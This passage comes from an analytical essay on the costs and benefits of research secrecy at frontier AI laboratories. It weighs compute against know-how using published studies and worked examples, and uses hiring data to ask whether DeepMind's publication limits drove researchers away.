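LeCun also argues that secrecy harms the laboratory itself, because researchers fool themselves. He has watched this happen in company laboratories, where an idea can rise through the hierarchy and look amazing because nobody has challenged it. He says peer review is unpleasant and often poor, but scientists who know they will face it use better methods from the start. The optimizer research supports his view only in part, since peer review missed the badly tuned AdamW that Wen and colleagues later found.

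Managers also benefit from outside opinion, because they are bad at guessing which basic research will matter in ten years. If a paper from their own laboratory wins a prize or collects hundreds of citations, they know to look at it again. LeCun imagines a company whose product teams have ignored one of its own software packages while the rest of the industry has adopted it. If the company had kept the package secret, nobody would have told it that the package was valuable. This is a real isolation loss, and quick experiments don't remove it, since a test on today's models may reveal little about an idea that needs years of work.

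LeCun thinks secrecy also makes hiring harder, because "a self-respecting scientist" will seldom join a company that forbids any discussion of the work. He gives this as the reason famously secretive companies struggle to build top research groups. A good idea may take twenty years to reach a product, or never reach one, so scientists need some earlier reward, which papers and citations provide.

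He concludes more generally that "the more secretive you become, the more you slow yourself down." He argues that a hard scientific problem needs the whole community because "nobody has a monopoly on good ideas", and he scorns small teams that say they will build human-level AI in secret.

LeCun goes further and says that any problem a group can solve in secret was probably not very difficult. That is hard to test, because any problem solved in secret can be called easy afterward. The atomic bomb was difficult to build by most standards, although the Manhattan Project had first brought in a large part of the relevant scientific community. The biggest AI laboratories employ thousands of people, so his example of ten people in a room is weak evidence about them.

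The same reasoning applies to secrecy between teams. A finished model combines the work of many teams, and if strangers can supply a missing idea or catch an error, so can colleagues on other teams. LeCun doesn't extend the argument to teams in the interview, but Szilard made essentially the same complaint about the uranium groups.

LeCun concedes that publication is most useful for basic research and becomes less useful as the work gets closer to a product. The details of product work depend on the company's own systems, many of them would not make a paper anyway, and a company that wants to keep its advantage has reason not to publish them. He would probably accept Amodei keeping many of his compute multipliers secret.

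So a lot depends on whether frontier AI is still a basic science. LeCun is sure that it is. In a December podcast, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he dismissed the plan of reaching superintelligence by training ever better language models as "just never going to work". If he is right, the big laboratories are guarding refinements to the wrong technology and have cut themselves off from the people who might find the right one. If he is wrong, most of the remaining work is closer to engineering, which by his own account needs publication least. Aschenbrenner also expected that new breakthroughs would be necessary, but he thought the laboratories would make them on their own.

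LeCun and Amodei both have a business interest in what they argue. LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, has raised $1.03 billion on the bet that language models are the wrong tool (Oreskovic, 2026, *Yann LeCun's raises $1 billion in bet against LLMs*). Amodei would gain from government protection of Anthropic's secrets. Neither interest makes their arguments wrong.

### An early attempt to weigh both sides

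In 2017 Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu still presented their latest AI research at conferences, and OpenAI had made openness part of its name. That year Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which examines what would happen if laboratories shared more or less. The paper focuses mainly on the consequences for society, but it also covers most of the benefits and drawbacks for the laboratory.

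Like LeCun, he thinks researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because a paper shows other employers how good its author is. The most talented young researchers have the most to gain from this, so a secretive laboratory risks losing the people it most wants. Secrecy also makes laboratories repeat each other's work.

Economists, on the other hand, have long argued that a firm will spend less on research if everybody can use the results for free. Bostrom thinks this is true only up to a point. Copying an idea takes time and effort, which gives its inventor a head start even without secrecy. The inventor may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. A mining company that finds a way to reach deep ore, for example, earns more from its own deposits even if other companies copy the technique. Compute could play the same role in AI, since the laboratory with the most chips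 can get the most out of a better training method, even if others have the method too. If so, the largest laboratories would lose less than small ones by publishing.

He also mentions "absorptive capacity", the economists' term for a firm's ability to understand and use other people's results. Firms do original research partly to maintain this ability. A laboratory can maintain it through its own research without publishing anything, which supports the idea that a large closed laboratory can keep learning from open research.

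Bostrom comes closest to comparing isolation loss with exclusion loss in his argument about laboratory size. He argues that large groups have a disproportionate advantage when all development is closed, because each laboratory has to make all the necessary discoveries itself. When development is open, a laboratory's chances of winning rise roughly in line with its size, because the winner may need only to add the last idea to those already shared.

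Suppose, as an invented example, that a new kind of model needs two separate discoveries. In a given year a small laboratory has a 20% chance of making each one, and a laboratory twice the size has a 40% chance. If somebody has already published the first discovery, their chances of finishing the job are 20% and 40%. If each has to make both discoveries alone, they are

0.2 × 0.2 = 4% and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.

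As LeCun would predict, isolation has badly hurt the large laboratory, cutting its chance of success from 40% to 16%. But it was twice as likely to succeed as its small rival and is now four times as likely, as Aschenbrenner would predict. Both can be right, because LeCun is measuring how fast the laboratory progresses and Aschenbrenner is measuring its lead over the rival.

Bostrom doesn't arrive at a general answer. He thinks it plausible that a single developer who shares more basic research speeds up AI as a whole. He is less sure that a rule making everyone share would do the same, because some firms might then invest less.

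### Little worth protecting

Both arguments so far assume that laboratories have valuable secrets. Shlegeris questions that in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a 2026 post he drafted and his colleague Anders edited. He doesn't think AI companies have "that much secret sauce".

His main evidence is that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, even though their makers have less compute and worse data. If the closed laboratories had methods worth ten times the compute, one would expect a much wider gap. Outsiders can also learn a good deal about how training works from open-weight models. Their makers withhold some details, such as the mixture of training data, but he thinks this matters little.

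Information also gets out in other ways. Employees of one company often hear gossip about another, and researchers sometimes tell Shlegeris things that sound to him like leaks of important secrets. Competition also forces companies to release their models sooner. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for about seven months after finishing the main stage of training, and he doubts that it could wait that long now.

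The best example of a valuable secret is probably the training method behind reasoning models. According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI had an early version, known as Q*, by November 2023 and released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. That gave it a lead of at least ten months, although OpenAI apparently believed, wrongly, that the other companies knew the method too. The lead did not last long after the release. Amodei said at CFR in early 2025 that OpenAI had made the first of these innovations and that Anthropic had since made others.

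Sometimes several laboratories find the same thing. Google DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. According to Shlegeris, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew these laws, so secrecy would not have kept them from those two rivals.

Around the time of the transformer paper, Amodei wrote a document arguing that large amounts of compute and data mattered more than clever design. He showed it to only a few people, partly, he told Patel, because reading about Szilard had inspired him. By 2023 he thought nobody would learn anything new from it. The secret may still have been worth having, because he and his colleagues were among the first to act on the idea, and they built Anthropic on it.

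The age of a secret therefore makes a large difference to its value. Amodei told CFR that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year through better methods. At that rate a two-year lead is worth 4² = 16 times the compute, but a three-month lead is worth only

4^(1/4) ≈ 1.4 times.

If rivals really do catch up within months, a laboratory gets little for its trouble even if secrecy costs it almost nothing.

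But Shlegeris was estimating what an outsider who works on AI safety misses by not having a job at a frontier company, which he puts at about 2.5 months of foresight. He was not estimating how far a rival would fall behind. Some of the most profitable secrets could be of no use to such an outsider. A trick that cuts the cost of training by a third, for example, would matter a great deal to a competitor and hardly at all to somebody studying whether models deceive their users.

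The evidence from open-weight models also has a weakness, which Buck and Anders point out in a footnote. Developers probably trained these models to a substantial extent by distillation, which requires someone else to build a better model first. The models may therefore be nearly as good as closed ones while their developers' methods are much further behind.

Shlegeris is also talking about the present. If a company's AI systems began to speed up its research and the company pulled well ahead, it would be under less pressure to release them, and its employees would know much more than outsiders. He expects companies to be most secretive when their information matters most.

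### People who accept the cost

Aschenbrenner wants strict secrecy even though it could slow laboratories down. He says that a 10% slowdown, for example, might well hurt a single company in competition with others. He argues that the country should accept it anyway, because it is better for American laboratories to keep an advantage at 90% of their speed than to go at full speed and have everything stolen.

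Secrecy that slows a lab by 10% helps it greatly if it cuts an otherwise equally fast rival to half speed, but backfires if the rival drops only to 95%. Aschenbrenner thinks the exclusion loss is large, while LeCun thinks the isolation loss is large. Shlegeris's remarks suggest that the exclusion loss is small at the moment, but he says little about the isolation loss.

The full programme that Aschenbrenner wants against a determined foreign government would slow research by more than the 10% in his example. Researchers would work in secure rooms built for classified material, with rigid barriers between projects and strict limits on outside software, and would have much less freedom to leave. *Situational Awareness* recommends starting early because a sudden crackdown later would slow research even more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect strict protection to reduce productivity.

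People who stress the cost don't always want everything in the open, either. LeCun accepts that a government might restrict publication for defence or safety, as long as it understands that it will "pay a price". Bostrom thinks openness probably speeds up AI, but worries that if everyone has the same algorithms, the leader may not be able to stop for, say, six months to finish its safety work without losing its place. Somebody who wants slower progress might even count the delay caused by secrecy as a benefit. So a person's support for secrecy doesn't reliably show how costly they think it is.

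### Where they disagree about the facts

- Compute and ideas. Aschenbrenner gives better methods about as much credit as more compute. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that even another invention as important as the transformer would probably not speed up progress very much, because it was already so fast. LeCun thinks that the field is still missing its most important ideas. If progress depends mainly on compute, outside ideas and the laboratory's own secrets are both worth less.
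- Staff. LeCun and Bostrom expect the best researchers to avoid laboratories that won't let them publish. Anthropic's experience suggests that a partly open laboratory may be able to keep them.
- Outside help. Aschenbrenner thinks that academics contribute little at the frontier, whereas LeCun credits shared software and published papers with much of the field's speed. Even if a closed laboratory goes on using both, outsiders cannot check work that they have never seen.
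- Barriers between teams. If only dozens of people need the details of a breakthrough, need-to-know rules should do little harm. They could do much more if the person who would have improved it works on something else and never hears of it.
- The life of a secret. Aschenbrenner expected protected secrets to give a lead of years, while Shlegeris sees few that have lasted and open-weight models close behind.
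- Automated research. Aschenbrenner fears that a thief could use a stolen AI researcher to catch up at once, and Shlegeris expects secrets to become more valuable if AI systems speed up research. LeCun thinks that AI will for a long time work like a staff of research assistants, with people deciding what to study. On his view a closed laboratory would still need good outside ideas, however many assistants it could run.

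## Whether compute or ideas set the pace

A shortage of computing power can change what a laboratory gains or loses by secrecy in three ways. Rivals that learn a secret method may have too few chips to benefit from it. They may also be unable to discover the method on their own if its benefits appear only in large training runs. Finally, outsiders with few chips can contribute less to a secretive laboratory, so it loses less by shutting them out.

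Even if compute matters more than ideas, secrecy may or may not benefit a laboratory. A small rival may be unable to use a hidden method, in which case hiding it gains the laboratory very little. But the same rival may also be unable to find the method on its own or improve it, so hiding it would work well and the laboratory would lose little by doing so.

### Company know-how in 809 language models

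Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have tried to measure what a company's private know-how is worth. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, and fitted this equation:

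Y = β₀ + β·log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

In this equation, a model's score depends on its compute, its release date, the company that made it and whatever is peculiar to that model. Y is the score in log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), where y is the share of correct answers after a correction for guessing. (Log-odds account for the last few points being harder to gain, since a score cannot pass 100%.) The compute c is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. The date term δ captures progress common to developers, and the company term ν is the "secret sauce". The remainder, ε, covers whatever else makes a model better or worse than the equation predicts. β₀ is a constant.

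Any of these effects can be turned into an amount of compute by dividing it by β and raising ten to the result. β is 0.79. Models from the last third of the period have a δ of 0.69 relative to those from the first third, so

10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5.

Shared progress had therefore made compute go 7.5 times as far in roughly a year and a half.

The researchers then used a technique from game theory that handles overlapping causes to estimate how much each factor contributed to the differences in score. Compute explains 32% of the differences among all 809 models and 45% among those of ten major developers. In their summary, they attribute 14–18% to the company, though its share reaches 34% in one of their narrower samples. Between a third and a half of the differences are specific to the individual model.

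At the frontier, compute accounts for much more. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much compute. Compute accounts for 77% of the older model's performance and 88% of the newer one's, which the paper rounds to 80–90%. Extra compute added 2.9 to the log-odds, shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between the two companies added 0.3. The term for the individual model subtracted 1.3, mostly because Llama 2 70B did unusually well for its compute compared with Meta's other models, and partly because GPT-4.5 did somewhat worse than the equation predicts for OpenAI.

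Know-how made more difference in small, cheap models. The compute that major developers needed to score 15% on the test fell 50-fold over the period, and companies' own methods contributed about as much to this as shared ones. The most efficient companies, Nvidia and Microsoft, got about 61 times as much from their compute as a comparison group of small developers did. The leading laboratories OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within a factor of two of one another, at about 10, 9 and 6 times the comparison group. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are so imprecise that these two may have had no advantage over the small developers.

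Models from the same company also differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. After adjusting for date, company and compute, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of this difference comes from specialisation, since a model tuned for programming may do badly on a general test, and some comes from trial and error. Someone who stole a company's usual methods could still produce a model as poor as the company's worse ones.

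### What the company effect leaves out and lets in

The company term includes algorithmic insights, but also good training data, skilled engineers and access to a larger "teacher" model for distillation. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the smallest major-developer model to pass the 15% mark, by cutting down a larger model that then served as its teacher. Minitron's compute total excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so part of what looks like a clever method is the benefit of having already trained a big model.

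The term also misses some secrets. It stays fixed for the two and a half years, so a trick that put a company ahead for six months goes into the remainder. If several laboratories independently discover the same trick and keep it secret, the gain counts as shared progress. The 14–18% could therefore be well above or well below the true value of companies' secrets.

The data also have weaknesses. OpenAI and other closed developers seldom disclose their compute, so the researchers took estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. They repeated the analysis without those models and again found that compute contributed most at the frontier. But the four contributions in that version add up to 1.2, while the paper gives their total as 2.5, which makes the check less reassuring. The 809 models also come from far fewer independent training efforts, because many are fine-tuned versions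 of the same base models.

The study's largest gap is reasoning models, which it leaves out because it has no data on the compute they use when solving a problem. It therefore misses OpenAI's early lead with them, which may have been the most valuable secret of the period. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. When the study's researchers added ten reasoning models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. Epoch AI also points to a recent year in which models kept improving without much growth in training compute.

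Compute and ideas are also hard to credit separately because a laboratory needs ideas to use the compute. Patel and Han (2026) argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that better model designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible. As a run grows, gradients can explode or vanish, memory runs out and communication between chips becomes too slow. Researchers have spent years solving these problems, but in a regression the benefit shows up as an effect of compute. A laboratory that suddenly received thousands of times as many chips would still have to learn or steal the know-how to train one model on all of them.

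### Methods that gain value with scale

A compute-equivalent gain is usually given as a single number, such as the 1.4-fold speedup of a new optimizer on small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead treats it as a function of scale. If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new one needs only C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that scale. Anyone can measure a constant f with a small experiment, but if f grows with C, a small experiment underestimates the gain at larger scales.

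They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time to measure how much it contributes. Their test model was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. A newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A better way of encoding each word's position cut it by a factor of 1.44, and replacing an older optimizer with AdamW cut it by 1.67. The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a steady range. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

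Multiplying the separate savings from four of these changes gives a factor of 3.55, but together they saved only a factor of 1.33. Someone who stole a list of such improvements and multiplied the advertised gains would greatly overestimate their combined effect.

The researchers then compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading language-model design before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, and recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. From this they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the error that no model could remove. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to get it down to 2.5. By contrast, a transformer without several of the improvements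 made since 2017 needed roughly the same multiple of the modern transformer's compute at every size.

This pattern may explain why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so widely. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested on small models made it less than ten times as efficient. When they extrapolated their results to the amount of compute used in 2023, the total gain rose to 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a corrected rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. Much of the progress that seemed to come from many new ideas may therefore have come from these two, which became more valuable as companies bought more chips.

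That calculation goes far beyond the data. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, and Epoch AI objects that the researchers extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The result depends heavily on the difference in slope between the LSTM and transformer curves. A 25% change in that difference moves the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curve stays fixed at a point inside the measured range. Somebody might also find better settings for a large LSTM, since few people have tried to scale up that design.

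This has some independent support. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, used the translation results in the original transformer paper to estimate a gain of 20 to 50 times over the best older systems, at much larger scales than those behind the 7.9-fold figure. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests that the effect is wider still. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Two later papers that Forethought cites estimated the gain at 7 and 20 times and found that it grows with compute.

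### A small and a large rival with the same secret

Suppose two laboratories still build LSTMs. The small one can use up to 10¹⁶ operations in a training run and the large one up to 10¹⁸, roughly the amounts an LSTM needs to reach the two thresholds in the experiment. Someone then leaks the transformer to both. The small laboratory can now match its previous best model with 7.9 times less compute, and the large one with 29 times less.

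In practice each would spend its whole budget and build a better model. In the fitted curves, the transformer's loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's in proportion to C^(−0.067). A transformer trained with compute C is therefore as good as an LSTM trained with compute proportional to

C^(0.093/0.067) ≈ C^1.39.

Before the leak, the large laboratory had 100 times as much compute as the small one. After it, matching the large laboratory's model with an LSTM would take 100^1.39, or about 600, times as much compute as matching the small laboratory's model. Both laboratories gained from the secret, but the small one fell further behind.

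A method that gave the same gain at every scale would have left the ratio at 100. A large laboratory therefore has little reason to fear that a much smaller one will overtake it with a stolen method whose gain grows with scale. A small laboratory that invents such a method has much more to fear from a leak, because a larger rival would gain more from it than the inventor could.

Less compute doesn't always leave a rival far behind. Sanderson and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with 2.8 million GPU-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed about the same or worse. The two models differ in several ways, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. Still, DeepSeek used a mixture-of-experts design, one of the methods that seem to need scale, so a company with about a tenth of Meta's GPU-hours evidently had enough compute to benefit from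 it. "Small" in the example above must therefore mean far smaller than DeepSeek.

Compute also affects who can discover a method. Suppose a researcher's first transformer is built so badly that it wastes nine-tenths of its compute. At the smaller scale, its advantage over an LSTM falls from 7.9 to 0.79, so it looks worse and the researcher may drop it. At the larger scale, the advantage falls from 29 to 2.9, which is still easy to see. Forethought makes this argument in general terms and concludes that such methods become very hard to miss as compute grows.

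Sanderson and colleagues saw the start of such a pattern with two variants of attention designed to use fewer computing resources. In a model of about 50 million parameters, the variants had compute-equivalent gains of 0.67 and 0.52, so both made training less efficient. In a model of about 110 million, the gains rose to 0.93 and 0.96. Neither variant overtook the standard method, so the experiment doesn't prove that they would do so at a larger size. The gain from layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, fell from 1.84 to 1.42. Someone with only the smaller model would have underrated the attention variants and overrated layer normalization.

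The same limit applies to help from outside. If a laboratory published a method that improves results only in its largest runs, a university group could suggest changes but could not repeat the result or test the changes properly. Keeping the method secret therefore deprives the laboratory of suggestions but of very little testing. The laboratory loses more when a method also improves small models, and the best evidence that many methods do comes from work on data.

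### How fast methods improve

The most quoted figure, a threefold gain in compute efficiency each year, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper fits a formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, treating better methods as extra parameters and data that grow at a steady rate. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. The formula includes the year but not the laboratory, so it assumes that everyone has equally good methods at any one time. It therefore can't be used to estimate how far one laboratory's methods were ahead of another's.

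Newer estimates disagree widely:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | About 3 times | The main training stage, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | About 2.1 times | The same years, extrapolated from very small models |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | Public designs and data, 2019–2025, in small training runs |
| Epoch AI | About 10 times, with a likely range of 2 to 50 | All training, including post-training; a best guess |

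Epoch AI lists other recent studies with central estimates of 3, 6 and 16 times a year. One common method is to compare models of equal ability and measure how fast their compute falls, but there are often only a handful to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold drop every month would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million times, a year. Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three published rates of three to four times a year have little to do with one another, partly because one concerns the cost of running models and the others concern training.

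These rates imply very different advantages for a laboratory with a secret. At 1.57 times a year, a rival whose methods are a year old can keep up by using 57% more compute, which a rich company might buy. The rival would need ten times the compute if the rate were 10 times a year. Aschenbrenner's estimate of half an order of magnitude, about 3.2 times, lies between them. Even the correct rate would usually overstate how much one laboratory's secrecy holds back its rivals, because they keep making discoveries and reading what others publish.

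Patel and Han's low figure comes from an unusually direct experiment. They took a public model design and a public collection of training text from each of several years, trained the combinations from scratch and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it about 15-fold, again less than the 44-fold reduction expected from multiplying the two gains. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, too few to show the full benefit of designs that need larger scale.

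If data matters that much at the frontier, much of a laboratory's advantage may lie outside its algorithmic insights. A clever way of filtering web pages is an insight that an employee could describe in a conversation, but the filtered text is a huge file that the laboratory can guard much as it guards its weights. Outsiders can improve filters with modest machines, so the laboratory would lose some useful help by hiding its own. But Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good.

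### Compute for experiments

Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The rest was not all spent on experiments, so the share that goes to testing ideas is uncertain. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, explained that tests need to be large because many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

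When experiment compute is the bottleneck, more ideas don't necessarily help. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 ideas a year at a useful size and one in twenty works. It finds 2.5 improvements a year on average. Another hundred ideas from outside would change nothing if they were no better than its own, because it could still test only 50. If outsiders had already filtered out enough failures that one in ten of their ideas worked, the laboratory could find five improvements with the same 50 tests. A laboratory therefore loses much more from isolation when it misses ideas that others have tested than when it misses untested ones. For methods that depend on scale, only another organisation with a great deal of compute can do that testing.

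The same arithmetic makes secrets more valuable to a thief. At one success in twenty, a rival has to run about twenty tests to find each improvement on its own, but it may need only one or two to check that a stolen method works on its own systems. A list of the other laboratory's failures would save compute too. These savings matter more to a rival with less compute, so a small rival that can't get the full benefit of a method may still save a large part of the compute it uses for research by stealing it.

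### Fissile material and rivals with equal compute

Compute limits AI laboratories somewhat as fissile material limited the Soviet bomb project, which had the American design years before it had enough plutonium to build it. But a bomb needs a minimum amount of material to explode, while a laboratory with too little compute for a frontier model can still train a weaker one and sell it. Better methods also let a laboratory do more with the compute it has, as the 50-fold fall in the compute needed for a modest test score shows.

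A shortage of compute, however, hinders discovery more than a shortage of fissile material did. Los Alamos could do much of its design work with calculations and ordinary explosives while the plants were still producing uranium and plutonium. An AI researcher who wants to know whether a method works at scale has to use the scarce compute itself. Compute may therefore protect a leading laboratory's secrets from poorer rivals better than fissile material protected the American bomb design, because those rivals can neither discover some of its methods nor use them fully.

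None of this protection works against a rival with the same compute. The 80–90% share that Mertens and colleagues found at the frontier describes models whose compute differed by a factor of thousands. If two laboratories train with equal amounts, compute explains none of the difference between them, and know-how, data and luck explain all of it. In the paper's regression for the larger models of major developers, OpenAI's company term is 0.28 higher than Google's and β is 0.47, so OpenAI's advantage is worth

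10^(0.28/0.47) ≈ 4 times the compute.

Across models of all sizes, the same comparison gives a factor of only 1.7, and both figures have wide margins of error. GPT-4.5 scored about 85% on the test. If the fourfold figure is right, a rival with the same compute and Google's average efficiency would have scored about 81%. That gap is tiny compared with the field's past progress, but to close it the rival would have had to pay for a training run four times as large.

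A rival of equal size can also make full use of a stolen method, so keeping the method from it can hurt it badly. The harm may not last long, because the rival will use its own large experiments to discover much of what a secretive laboratory has found.

Isolation also does more harm between equals, because the people best able to test a laboratory's ideas work for its competitors. If two laboratories each test 50 different ideas and find 2.5 improvements, sharing their results would give each of them five. If neither shares, they stay level at 2.5. If only one shares, it has 2.5 and the other has five. Each therefore has a reason to stay silent, even though both would progress faster by sharing.

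## Researchers' wish to publish and their freedom to leave

The people best able to test a laboratory's ideas may work for its competitors, but they can change employers, and many do. Researchers who cannot publish get less out of a job, so a secretive laboratory has to pay more or go without some of the people it wants. Researchers who leave take tacit knowledge with them. Their old laboratory loses their skill, which is an isolation loss if secrecy drove them out. The exclusion loss also shrinks, because their new laboratory gains part of what secrecy was supposed to keep from it.

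### Why wartime scientists stayed

The Manhattan Project had much less of this trouble. Many of its physicists had fled Hitler's Europe and feared that Germany would get the bomb first, so they were willing to take jobs they could not write about. Not publishing didn't put them behind their colleagues, most of whom were also doing war work. Anyone who passed on what they knew risked prison, and no other American employer was building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos late in 1944 because he no longer believed that Germany would build one. He went back to the University of Liverpool rather than joining a rival project.

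Government cryptographers accepted an even longer silence. Clifford Cocks waited 24 years for GCHQ to acknowledge his work on public-key encryption.

An AI researcher who dislikes a laboratory's rules can join a competitor or start a company. David Silver, who helped create the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence. Investors put $1.1 billion into its first funding round and now value it at $5.1 billion, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Fortune, 2026).

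### The price of a ban on publishing

Economists have tried to measure what the right to publish is worth to scientists. Comparing the salaries of different people is misleading, because the most able scientists may get both better pay and more freedom. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, therefore studied postdoctoral biologists with several job offers and compared the offers each person received. In the working-paper version, firms that let their scientists publish paid 25% less on average. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, put the difference for research jobs in industry at roughly 20%.

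If AI researchers valued publishing as much as Stern's biologists did, someone who would work for $750,000 with the right to publish would want $1 million without it. Banning publication would then cost a laboratory with 1,000 such researchers $250 million a year. A rich laboratory can afford that, since it is about 5% of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Sanders and Schneier note that Meta reportedly offered a single researcher the same amount over four years.

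But 25% is an average over people who value publication very differently. An engineer who never wanted to write papers needs no extra pay, while a young researcher who has no other way to prove their ability may refuse any reasonable salary. So a secretive laboratory might fill its posts at moderate cost and still fail to hire some people it badly wants.

### DeepMind's stricter rules

Google DeepMind made its name with published research, such as its work on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had made publishing harder for its staff. Seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company held some papers on generative AI, the kind that produces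 text or images, for six months if it considered them strategically sensitive.

Amodei's estimate that better methods cut the cost of a given performance fourfold a year gives a rough ceiling on what that delay was worth. Half a year of progress is equal to

4^(1/2) = 2 times the compute,

and a rival would fall that far behind only if it found nothing on its own in the meantime.

The rules seem to have protected Google's reputation as well as its methods. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Withholding such a paper annoys its authors as much as withholding one about methods, but it does little to protect a technical lead.

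One unhappy staff member said that DeepMind would not release the transformer paper today, Mora reports in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that others called a ban on publishing a career killer, and that for some it was a direct reason to leave. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to the wider field.

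A month before the report, the well-known security researcher Carlini (2025) had announced his own departure in *Career Update*. He remembered Google Brain, the company's other AI laboratory, as by far the best place to do research in an open environment, and called its merger into DeepMind the most important change since he joined. He was going to Anthropic for a year to continue his research on how attackers can fool AI models.

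### Hiring and departures at four laboratories

Zeki Data, a British company that analyses the movement of technical staff, has since published figures on how DeepMind competes for people. It followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, using public information that it compiled in August 2026. It left out managers and executives, and it may have missed some staff who can't be found in public sources. Its main measure is a ratio:

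R = people hired ÷ people who left

A company with a ratio of 2 hires two people for every one it loses. Nolan reports these values, together with the growth in research and engineering staff:

| Laboratory | Hires per departure | Growth in staff per year |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 12 in spring 2023, about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| Meta | 3 in 2025 | Not reported |
| OpenAI | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
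| Anthropic | 22 in 2025 | 152% |

The ratio of hires to departures is a poor guide to how unhappy the staff are, because fast growth raises it. Suppose two laboratories each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 in a year. If one hires 200 people and the other 1,000, their ratios are 2 and 10, even though researchers left both at the same rate. Some of Anthropic's advantage must come from its growth. DeepMind's decline could be due to slower hiring, more departures or both.

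Zeki also found that DeepMind made 49% of the hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI gained the most. DeepMind would have lost some share as competitors expanded, even if its rules had stayed the same.

### Did the publication rules drive people out?

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, points out that DeepMind's figures worsened as it tightened its publication rules. His researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. But the timing is weak evidence. Nolan gives the ratio only for 2023 and 2026, so it is unclear whether it fell faster after the rules took effect. Google also merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, when the ratio was still about 12, and the combined laboratory then concentrated increasingly on Gemini, Google's family of AI models.

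Earlier figures suggest that Anthropic was already gaining engineers from its rivals. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the venture capital firm SignalFire had counted almost 11 engineers moving from DeepMind to Anthropic for each one who went the other way. That was only two months after the Financial Times story, and people usually take some time to change jobs. DeepMind's rules could still have contributed, since staff may have felt them before the newspaper heard of them. But SignalFire also counted eight engineers moving from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who went the other way, and DeepMind's rules can't explain those moves.

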